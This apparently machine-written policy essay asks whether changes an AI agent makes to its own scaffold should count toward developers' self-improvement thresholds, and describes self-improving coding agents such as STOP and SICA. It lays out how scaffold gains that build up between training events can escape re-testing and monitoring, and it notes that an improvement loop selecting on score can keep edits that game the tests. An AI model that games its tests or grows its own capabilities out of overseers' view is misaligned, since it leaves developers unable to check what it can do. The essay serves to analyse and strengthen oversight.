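# Should Changes an AI Agent Makes to Its Own Scaffold Count Toward Self-Improvement Safety Thresholds?

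## What does it mean for an agent to modify its own scaffold?

An AI agent is a trained model together with the software, called a scaffold, that lets the model act. The scaffold holds the model's instructions, stores its notes, gives it tools and determines what happens after each step. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but with a scaffold it can open files, run programs, read the results and continue until the job is done. Some agents can also edit their own scaffold. Coding agents are the most obvious example, because they can edit programs and the scaffold is itself a program.

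Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, had a coding agent rewrite its own source code over successive generations. They then tested it on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, where the original version scored 60.0 percent and the rewritten version scored 85.6 percent. The agent used the same language model throughout, with no further training.

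That agent has improved itself in the ordinary sense of the words, but it is harder to say whether it has done what AI developers' safety policies are meant to catch. These published policies, called safety frameworks, state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Their thresholds are the levels of capability, or of speed-up in AI research, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Self-improvement has a threshold because an AI system that helps build better AI systems could lead to their being developed faster than people can test and secure them.

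### What an agent is made of

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A model is called frozen when its weights stay unchanged. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is everything around the model. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng compares the scaffold to an operating system because it governs how the model plans, calls tools, manages its input text, stores its work and checks results.

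Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write the whole agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic (the orchestration code that routes and schedules the work). An agent's behavior depends on both θ and Σ, so a change to either can alter what the agent can do.

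Prompts are the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts. In Promptbreeder, one of the systems Weng reviews, a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt for a task, and the system keeps the versions that score well. Memory covers what the agent stores between jobs and the rules for storing and retrieving it. Agentic Context Engineering has the model draw lessons from its successes and failures and adds them to a running playbook as separate entries. The entries are kept separate because details tend to get lost when a model keeps rewriting one long text. The orchestration code controls how the work proceeds, such as how many candidate answers to draft and when to stop. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-4 rewrote a short program for improving other programs, and some of the new versions explored several candidate solutions side by side.

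An agent can also build tools for itself. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes an agent stuck on a flaky test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code under test. The agent can't tell a good repair from a bad one while the test is unreliable, so it writes a small script that isolates the test. The script lets it check repairs it couldn't check before, and remains available for every later round of work. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but an agent would need only a command line and Python to do it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes an agent that has both.

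Whether the script counts as a change to the scaffold depends on how long the agent keeps it. The survey by Ren and colleagues sets apart an agent's passing state (its current plan, its short-term working memory), which the agent normally discards when the task ends. A change to Σ is meant to outlast the task. By this standard, the agent modifies its scaffold if it saves the script and uses it next month on another project, but not if it deletes the script once it has fixed the bug. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are less strict and require only that the script survive into later rounds of the same session. The stricter reading suits safety policy better because a developer has nothing new to test if a change disappears with the session.

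The survey also writes the process as an update rule. With some detail left out, one step of scaffold self-modification is

Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σₜ, s), with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

The signal s is something the agent produces by running, such as a test result, a critique of its own work, or a proposed edit. U is the mechanism that turns the signal into a lasting change, and in the second equation the weights stay the same. This is *self*-modification because s comes from the agent's own activity, though U may well be code that people wrote. In the coding experiment by Ren and colleagues, the agent's model proposed and merged the edits, while the researchers' scripts checked that each new version would run before it replaced the old one.

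The amount of human help in the loop has long complicated the question of what counts as self-modification. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a user who read the output and threw out the rules that led nowhere.

### More attempts, a new scaffold, new weights

A score can rise during self-directed work for different reasons, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that people usually treat them as the same. The flaky test shows how one reason can apply without another.

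Suppose the agent never writes its script and instead drafts fifty repairs where it used to draft five, then submits the one that passes most often. Its scaffold hasn't changed. The agent uses more test-time compute, which is computing power used while the model works on a task, to search more thoroughly among repairs it could already produce. The gain disappears when the extra attempts stop.

Writing the script and keeping it is different, because the agent can then confirm repairs it would earlier have had to guess at, and can do so again tomorrow without drafting fifty of them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that extra attempts explore the set of changes an agent can already reach, while a new tool may enlarge that set. They compare the agent to a craftsman whose workshop improves, since better tools let him do more without making his hands more dexterous. They hypothesize that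 a rewritten scaffold extends an agent's reach, and they designed an experiment to test this by holding the model fixed and adding scaffold capabilities one at a time, but they did not run it.

A third developer might train the model on records of its own debugging sessions until it can handle flaky tests without a script. That changes the weights, θ. Weights can also change after release, as in test-time training, which updates them while the model is in use. The scaffold can even be the means of changing them. In SEAL, the model writes its own training material and is then trained on it. This counts as a weight change, whatever triggered it, because the result is a different model.

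An auditor who asks only whether the weights have changed will therefore catch retraining but miss the script. This matters in practice because developers schedule re-testing largely around training events, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' reading of the published frameworks. Developers do test their models with strong scaffolds, but an agent that rewrites its tools between training events may not prompt a re-test.

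Scaffold changes and weight changes differ in how serious they are. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes scaffold changes as typically faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context, whereas weight changes take longer, cost much more and affect the model's behavior generally. A reviewer can also read a script line by line, which nobody can do with a weight update. These differences are reasons to treat scaffold changes more lightly. But because scaffold changes are fast and inexpensive, an agent can make a great many of them between safety tests, and being able to review them helps only if someone actually does so.

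Weight changes and scaffold changes also act on different things. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, usually assumes that the agent has a fixed set of actions and a fixed way of observing the world. Training the weights makes the agent choose better within that arrangement. A scaffold change alters the arrangement. A new tool gives the agent actions it did not have before, and a new memory system changes what the model sees when it chooses. A frozen model is therefore weaker evidence of unchanged behavior than it sounds.

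### When self-improvement is recursive

The survey defines self-improvement as any lasting change that an agent makes to its own weights or scaffold based on its own experience. For self-improvement to be recursive, the improvement must also make the system better at producing the next one.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument was about machines that build other machines, and he did not specify which part of the machine would change.

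Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked readers to picture an AI given the ordinary programming task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI happens to use the old algorithm for its own memory. If it succeeds, it can install the new one in itself and begin its next task with a better mind.

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year in interest. If an investor spends the interest, the total collected grows linearly, y = m·t. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the total grows at a rate proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, so it grows exponentially. He meant only to show that a feedback loop makes past trends a poor guide, and did not believe such equations could describe a real self-improving AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, makes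 the same distinction between a steady run of improvements and improvements to the ability to improve.

By this standard, the test script is a modest form of self-improvement because it helps the agent fix bugs. It would become part of a recursive process if it also helped the improver, the part of the system that proposes and selects changes to the agent. The survey by Ren and colleagues draws a related distinction between skills that act on a task and skills that act on the agent's own configuration, such as a routine for writing new tools. When an agent improves a skill of the second kind, the improver gets better. Promptbreeder does this on a small scale, because it revises the instructions for rewriting prompts as well as the prompts.

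For coding agents, getting better at the task is hard to separate from getting better at self-improvement. The agent's scaffold is a program, and changing it is a coding task, so a tool that helps the agent fix other people's bugs may help just as much when it next works on its own code. Even so, each round of self-improvement could yield less than the last.

Yudkowsky drew another boundary, between the algorithms that do the thinking and the knowledge that thinking produces. He counted science as knowledge, because people who invented the scientific method became far better at discovery but still had the same brains. "Recursion that can rewrite the cognitive level is worth distinguishing," he wrote. An agent that adds advice to its prompt or lessons to its playbook looks a lot like a person taking notes. Rewriting the code that retrieves memories, which belongs to Σ in the survey's notation,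 looks more like his own example of rewriting the cognitive level. But in today's agents, the hidden, computation-heavy processing he had in mind when he spoke of brain circuitry happens mostly in the weights. His test therefore gives different answers for different parts of a scaffold.

Current usage doesn't settle the question either. Weng uses the term for a model that rewrites its own weights and, more broadly, for one that improves its training pipeline or its "deployment system", which includes the scaffold. She thinks the near-term path to recursive self-improvement is unlikely to begin with models that edit their weights directly. She expects scaffolds to become what AI systems optimize, and better scaffolds to help automate the research that produces better models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as AI systems helping to train their successors,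 so a rewritten scaffold would count only if it contributed to a training run.

The disagreement is partly over what the "self" is. Eryk Salvaggio raises this question directly in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He is skeptical of much of the talk about runaway improvement, and he suggests that where people draw a system's boundary affects what they can understand about its abilities. The coding agent that went from 60.0 to 85.6 percent modified itself repeatedly if the self is the pair (θ, Σ), but not at all if the self is θ alone. The pair is the better choice for judging what an agent can do, because the agent uses both θ and Σ to perform its tasks.

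That boundary may also shift over time. Weng thinks models may eventually absorb many of the improvements that now live in scaffolds, much as hand-written prompt tricks became less important once training made models better at following instructions. For example, an agent today might save a script for isolating flaky tests, and a later model could isolate them unprompted.

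## What do the developers' safety frameworks count today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions scaffolds in those thresholds, so whether a rewritten scaffold counts depends on how one reads them. It also depends on each policy's rules for how the developer tests and when it has to test again. A developer could define self-improvement broadly enough to include a new scaffold and test every model with excellent scaffolds, but still have no rule requiring another test when an agent rewrites its scaffold a month later.

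Suppose a developer tests a coding agent, finds it well below the threshold, and puts it to work on the company's own research code. Over the next two months, the agent repeatedly rewrites its scaffold, and its score on a set of engineering problems rises from 60 to 85 percent, although nobody retrains the model. Ren and colleagues measured a gain of about this size.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines AI self-improvement as any ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, expressly including the ability to make itself more capable. The definition does not limit that improvement to changes in the weights.

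OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework is still version 2, dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the compute thresholds found in law. This is relevant to scaffold changes because an agent can make them without using any training compute.

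OpenAI sets two levels. A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to meet its High standard for security controls. A model reaches Critical when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

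- a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent"
- a lagging indicator, in which the model causes "a generational model improvement" in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months"

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

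Some of this wording fits gains from the scaffold alone better than the rest does. High depends on how much help researchers get, and researchers work with agents, so a better scaffold brings OpenAI closer to High just as a better model would. The leading indicator for Critical explicitly refers to an agent, so the coding agent in the example would meet it with its original weights if it became a superhuman research scientist by rewriting its scaffold.

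The lagging indicator is harder to apply, because it requires a generational *model* improvement. An agent could keep making its scaffold clearly better without ever producing a new model. On a literal reading, those changes would count only once they helped OpenAI train better models faster, which is close to Simon Willison's narrow use of "recursive self-improvement". OpenAI may not have intended so literal a reading, but it does include the surrounding equipment in other definitions in the same table. Its Critical level for cybersecurity begins with "a tool-augmented model", and the one for biology includes a model that someone connects to tools and laboratory equipment.

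OpenAI wants to measure the full capability that an adversary could extract from a model, so its testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Evaluators call this effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. The adversary here is someone trying to misuse the model, which doesn't describe self-improvement well. OpenAI's own staff are the people best placed to build a powerful research agent, and in the example the agent itself is the builder. Testing with presently available scaffolds also leaves out the one the agent will write next month.

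OpenAI acknowledges that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, so it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It promises to allow for this uncertainty, watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. However, it doesn't quantify the allowance, and a promise to reassess evaluations is weaker than a promise to retest the model.

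OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report (its account of the planned protections) already addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release and "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially raises the capability frontier. Significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, also count if they make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Incremental updates count if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

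The coding agent could well qualify under this list, since it is an internal agent and a jump from 60 to 85 percent may be a substantial increase. But the clause on agentic systems requires tests only for a system that raises the frontier substantially, and the obvious way to find out whether a system does that is to run those same tests. The increase is also easier to miss in a scaffold that changes a little every night than in a new model, because the scaffold has no known release date and no one at the company decides to deploy it. In ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model.

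Covered models go through automated tests for which OpenAI has set indicative scores in advance. The same committee receives the results in a Capabilities Report and weighs them with all other available evidence. The committee can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation. So a scaffold gain that the automated tests missed could in principle still affect the decision if someone brought it to the committee.

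OpenAI has been changing its practice faster than its framework. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its unreleased Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that the company requires for all use of Astra with tools. The monitors examine the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its activity. An agent edits its scaffold through tool actions, so the monitors would examine those edits too. But they look for problems such as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, which wouldn't include an edit that only makes the agent a better researcher.

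Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using its existing framework. In September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under that framework, the first such rating for any of its models, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and reported that the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. This requirement would be strict, but it is tied to training, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold between training runs wouldn't trigger it. The closest thing to a check on such an agent is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, which gives alignment tests and close monitoring of behavior as the safeguards for models used inside the company.

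### A critique of OpenAI's Critical level

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the Critical level takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

The argument that the lagging indicator would apply too late rests mostly on a calculation. The author takes "several months" to mean six, supposes that progress jumps straight to five times its 2024 speed and stays there, and concludes that roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the indicator applied. The correct figure is two and a half years (5 × 0.5), which is still a lot. In OpenAI's example of one generation every four weeks, six months is enough for six generations. The author also expects progress to keep accelerating, to ten or twenty times the old speed. The leading indicator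 is dismissed briefly, because the author thinks an agent already better than the best human researchers comes too late to serve as a warning.

OpenAI doesn't have to wait for either indicator before acting. Under its framework, it starts work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, and models "forecasted to reach" Critical also need extra safeguards during development. OpenAI also intends the High level as an earlier warning. Still, the only safeguard its table lists for High self-improvement is better security, and the halt comes only at Critical.

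The complaint about measurement is stronger. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or put a number on "several". The post cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of how fast pre-training algorithms become more efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The author suggests that a fivefold acceleration might therefore already fall within the measurement error. The interval spans only a factor of three, so the suggestion also depends on the author's claim that recent leaps came from post-training (including reasoning and tool use), where measurement is even less precise. This imprecision directly affects scaffolds, because nobody can say how many generations a scaffold gain is worth without knowing how large one generation is.

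The author addresses who decides by citing the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's report on that model's safety tests. Outside organizations had evaluated the model's biological and cyber capabilities, but none had evaluated self-improvement. The author also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the clause's conditions, which require it to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the rival, and determine that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

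The proposed remedy is an independent body and a concrete threshold, based on the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The author would halt development when it passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS without AI help, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Such a threshold would treat scaffolds differently than OpenAI's lagging indicator does. Evaluators measure a time horizon by running the model in a scaffold, so a better scaffold can lengthen the measured horizon without a new model, but only if someone repeats the measurement.

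In one exchange under the post, in which nobody defended OpenAI's wording, a reader argued for stopping now because every new model makes a later pause harder. The reply was that a pause now would be ideal, but a line set in the future is easier to accept politically.

Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration of AI progress, and OpenAI's is fivefold. The author considers Anthropic stricter because its threshold is lower, but what Anthropic must do on reaching its threshold is much milder than what OpenAI must do on reaching its own.

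### Anthropic

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy split the threshold into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

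The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* governed deployment model by model. The company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold, once it had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model didn't need stronger safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the lower threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its framework, a complete rewrite. The new threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity.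 In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubled progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

The text now in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the other, AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated AI research. Anthropic spells this out in two conditions:

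- It observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

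A footnote shows how demanding this is. If a developer normally triples its computing power each year and also uses it 3 times as efficiently, its effective scale-up for the year is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the scale-up has to reach about 9 × 9 = 81.

If AI agents doubled the pace of efficiency gains from the same baseline, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, while computing power still grew 3-fold, the total scale-up would be 3 × 9 = 27. Progress multiplies from year to year, so the speedup is the ratio of the logarithms, log 27 / log 9 = 1.5. Overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, short of the threshold. To reach the threshold of 81 with the same growth in computing power, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold a year, three times its usual pace. Doubling what each researcher gets done could fall even further short because,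 as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, without restricting them to what the weights contribute, although people usually associate the two ingredients of its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency, with training. A rewritten scaffold could therefore count both as automated engineering that speeds up research and, if Anthropic measures capabilities by what its agents can do, as part of the resulting capabilities. The condition about causes favors counting it, since an agent that improves its own scaffold is a clear case of automated engineering. The replacement test also includes scaffolds, because a model can do an engineer's job only with tools and files. However, a scaffold that matches the engineer by running the model a great many times might exceed the test's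 cost limit.

Still, a threshold this broad won't measure the effect of a single scaffold. The coding agent's improvement from 60 to 85 percent would be counted only as part of a company-wide total, and Anthropic would cross the threshold only if many such gains, combined with all other automation, doubled the overall pace.

Anthropic has declared the threshold met. It did so in a filing to the US securities regulator on November 10, 2026, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card is about one model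 and the filing is about where the company's research is going. A few days before the filing, METR, an outside reviewer, judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

A developer can now cross a self-improvement threshold without identifying a particular model that crossed it. A gain can therefore count without anyone attributing it to the model's weights, but nobody is required to find out how much of the acceleration came from scaffolds.

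Crossing Anthropic's threshold has milder consequences than a halt. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, systematic alignment assessments, internal attacks on its own safeguards, and published Risk Reports with outside review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause development, but it doesn't require a pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The LessWrong comparison is therefore less flattering to Anthropic than it looks, because Anthropic's threshold comes earlier but crossing it triggers less.

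Anthropic commits to less than OpenAI does on testing. The company says in version 3.4 of its policy that it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the policy relies on developers making a strong case for safety. That leaves the choice of scaffold to whoever runs the evaluation, which has caused problems before. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model drafts many answers and the tester keeps the best. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps.

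The assessment schedule has also changed. The October 2024 policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied on Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, and in May 2026 it refined its approach to off-cycle updates about individual models. Each Risk Report describes the models as of a particular date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on coverage dates, and METR refers to the models it reviewed as the "July 15th models". If an agent began rewriting its scaffold on July 16, Anthropic would most naturally discuss the effect in the next report or an off-cycle update.

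Anthropic might notice a rise in capability sooner through its logs. It plans to collect records of all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for security threats, for worrying behavior by people or models, and for training processes or data that conflict with its published principles for Claude. An agent's edits to its own scaffold could well be in those records. But Anthropic's list of things to search for doesn't include rises in capability, so someone would have to add them.

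Anthropic plans a further policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company said in an October roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may need a companion policy on the pace of AI development.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's elicitation rule requires testers to consider what people will build with a model later, whereas OpenAI's testers use the best scaffold available at the time of testing. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which took effect on April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind tests with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model" (quoted in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues). Inference compute is another name for test-time compute.

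In principle, this could account for self-written scaffolds at the first test. If the testers of the coding agent had foreseen that it would reach 85 percent, they would have judged it at 85 percent from the start and learned nothing new from the later rewriting. In practice, testers can make a fair guess about a scaffold their colleagues are already building, but they would find it much harder to predict what an agent's scaffold will look like after two months of its own edits.

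The thresholds themselves concern the effect on research. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind set two levels for machine-learning research. A model reached one if its use had already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Under either level, a scaffold gain counts to the extent that it speeds up or replaces researchers' work, much as it does at Anthropic. An agent that rewrote its scaffold and then only fixed bugs in a shopping website would come no closer to either level.

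Google DeepMind's framework triggers a new test when a post-training run is completed, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model that has already learned from a huge body of text to follow instructions and solve problems. The coding agent had no post-training run during its two months, so this rule would not trigger a new test.

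### Tests that follow training

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues criticize developers for tying re-tests to training events. By their account, developers allow for scaffold improvements between tests with a safety margin around the tested model. But the developer sets a fixed margin on the day of the test. If an agent can then extend its own abilities by writing new tools, the margin has to cover growth that nobody is scheduled to check.

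This description fits Google DeepMind, at least in the passages that the paper quotes. It fits OpenAI less well. The quotations from OpenAI's framework are accurate, but most of the items on OpenAI's list of what it tests are deployments, not training events. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do call the clause on agentic systems a scaffold-side trigger, though one that leaves a lot to the company's discretion. They leave out the clause on changed deployment conditions, which mentions significant new features and could also apply to a scaffold. OpenAI's weakness is therefore somewhat different from the one they describe, because a scaffold could set off its triggers, but only if someone at the company first judges that the change is large.

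The paper's description of Anthropic's policy looks out of date. The paper cites version 3.4 for two triggers, a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" and six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Anthropic's version history places the six-month interval in version 2.0, from October 2024, before the complete rewrite of February 2026. The paper also quotes Anthropic as saying that the science of evaluations isn't mature enough to fix a precise buffer between current models and a threshold. That matches another change from October 2024, when the company explained that its techniques couldn't yet make such predictions confidently. Both passages suit a policy that tested one model at a time against a capability level, so they are a poor guide to the current one, which relies on periodic Risk Reports and a judgment about the company's overall pace.

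The corrections don't solve the problem for the coding agent's developer, however. None of the triggers described here is met simply because an agent has changed its own scaffold. Google DeepMind's depends on a training run, OpenAI's on a judgment that the gain is substantial, and Anthropic's threshold on a doubling of overall progress. People would probably notice a large, sudden gain from a scaffold change, and OpenAI and Anthropic could then use the discretion they have left themselves. A gain that builds up over hundreds of small edits is more likely to be missed.

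A new test might not reveal what had happened either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues find a similar gap in the evaluation software Inspect, which defines a test as a dataset, a solver (the scaffold that attempts the problems) and a scorer. Evaluators can therefore record exactly which scaffold a test started with. But the standard description doesn't include whether the agent extended its own abilities during the run, for example by writing a tool that made later problems easier. The evaluator gets a score for the agent but would have to look elsewhere to find such a change.

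The table compares how the three policies apply to an agent that rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay the same.

| Developer | Does a gain from the scaffold alone count? | Do the tests use strong scaffolds? | Would a scaffold change trigger a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Yes for High and for a "superhuman research-scientist agent"; doubtful for "a generational model improvement" | Yes, the best available at the time | Only if OpenAI judges that the agent substantially raises the capability frontier, or that new features have made its earlier reports inapplicable |
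| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Only as a contribution to doubled AI progress, or to replacing all research staff | The policy leaves the choice of evaluations open | The threshold names no such trigger; a Risk Report or off-cycle update could take it up |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | Through its effect on AI research, going by the levels in version 3.0 | Yes, with an eye to systems that people will probably build later | No, if the trigger is a finished post-training run, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report |

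## How do agents rewrite their scaffolds, and how much do they gain?

An agent usually rewrites its scaffold by attempting some tasks, finding out what went wrong, editing its own code and trying again. In experiments since 2025, this has raised scores by 2 to more than 40 percentage points without changing the model. The smallest gain came from a scaffold that experts had already tuned, and some of the largest came from agents that started with crude tools.

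### The improvement loop

In its simplest form, the loop looks like this:

```
scaffold = starting scaffold
score, logs = run(model, scaffold, tasks)

repeat N times:
    diagnosis = read(logs of failed tasks)
    candidate = edit(scaffold, diagnosis)
    new_score, new_logs = run(model, candidate, tasks)
    if new_score > score:
        scaffold, score, logs = candidate, new_score, new_logs

return scaffold
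```

The run step produces a score (the share of tasks solved) and logs of every prompt, command and output. The improver, which in most systems is the agent itself or an earlier version of it, reads these results and edits the scaffold. Every step uses the model, but none changes its weights.

Suppose a coding agent can change a file only by writing the whole file out again. It runs out of time on long files, and its logs fill up with unchanged code. The improver identifies the problem from the logs and adds a command that replaces a few lines at a time. The new version attempts the same tasks. If it solves more of them, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the loop discards the edit. Because the loop selects only on the score, it can also keep an edit that games the tests.

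Testing is a large part of the expense. Trying 25 versions on 60 tasks each takes 1,500 attempts, and each attempt at a real software problem can take minutes and cost a dollar or more. Much of the later work is therefore aimed at learning more from each attempt or avoiding the attempts altogether.

### The systems of 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which starts with a simple program called an improver. The improver took another program and a way of scoring it, asked a language model for better versions, and returned the best one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers scored higher than the original, but with weaker models they scored lower. STOP worked only on algorithmic puzzles such as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison point out in *A Self-Improving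 Coding Agent* (2025) that it couldn't take on arbitrary software work.

Their own system, SICA, could. Earlier research on automated agent design had used one agent to improve another, whereas SICA has a single coding agent that edits its whole codebase. In each round, the best version so far reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and implements it. "Best" depends on more than the number of tasks solved. Robeyns and colleagues scored each version by

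U = 0.5·s + 0.25·(1 − min(1, c/$10)) + 0.25·(1 − min(1, t/300))

where s is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost of a problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. If the agent ran past 300 seconds on a problem, they halved U. A version could therefore win by being faster or cheaper without solving anything new.

SICA ran for 15 rounds in 2025, mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for harder reasoning. Its main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real open-source software. The score rose from 17 percent for the original version to 53 percent for version 14.

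SICA's edits were ordinary programming. Its first version could change a file only by overwriting it, which was slow and used many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that users pay for). SICA then wrote "smart" editing tools that replace a range of lines or apply a compact list of changes. In round 9 it built a tool that finds where a program defines a symbol, such as a function name. The tool parses the code into a map of its structure, so it can distinguish a function's definition from mentions of it. Robeyns and colleagues think this design may have exploited the fact that most of their test code was in Python.

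SICA's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 27 to 47 percent in the round that added the symbol finder. The tool probably accounts for some of the gain, but scores varied widely between versions. Version 13 fell back to 27 percent, and version 14 then reached the highest score of any version.

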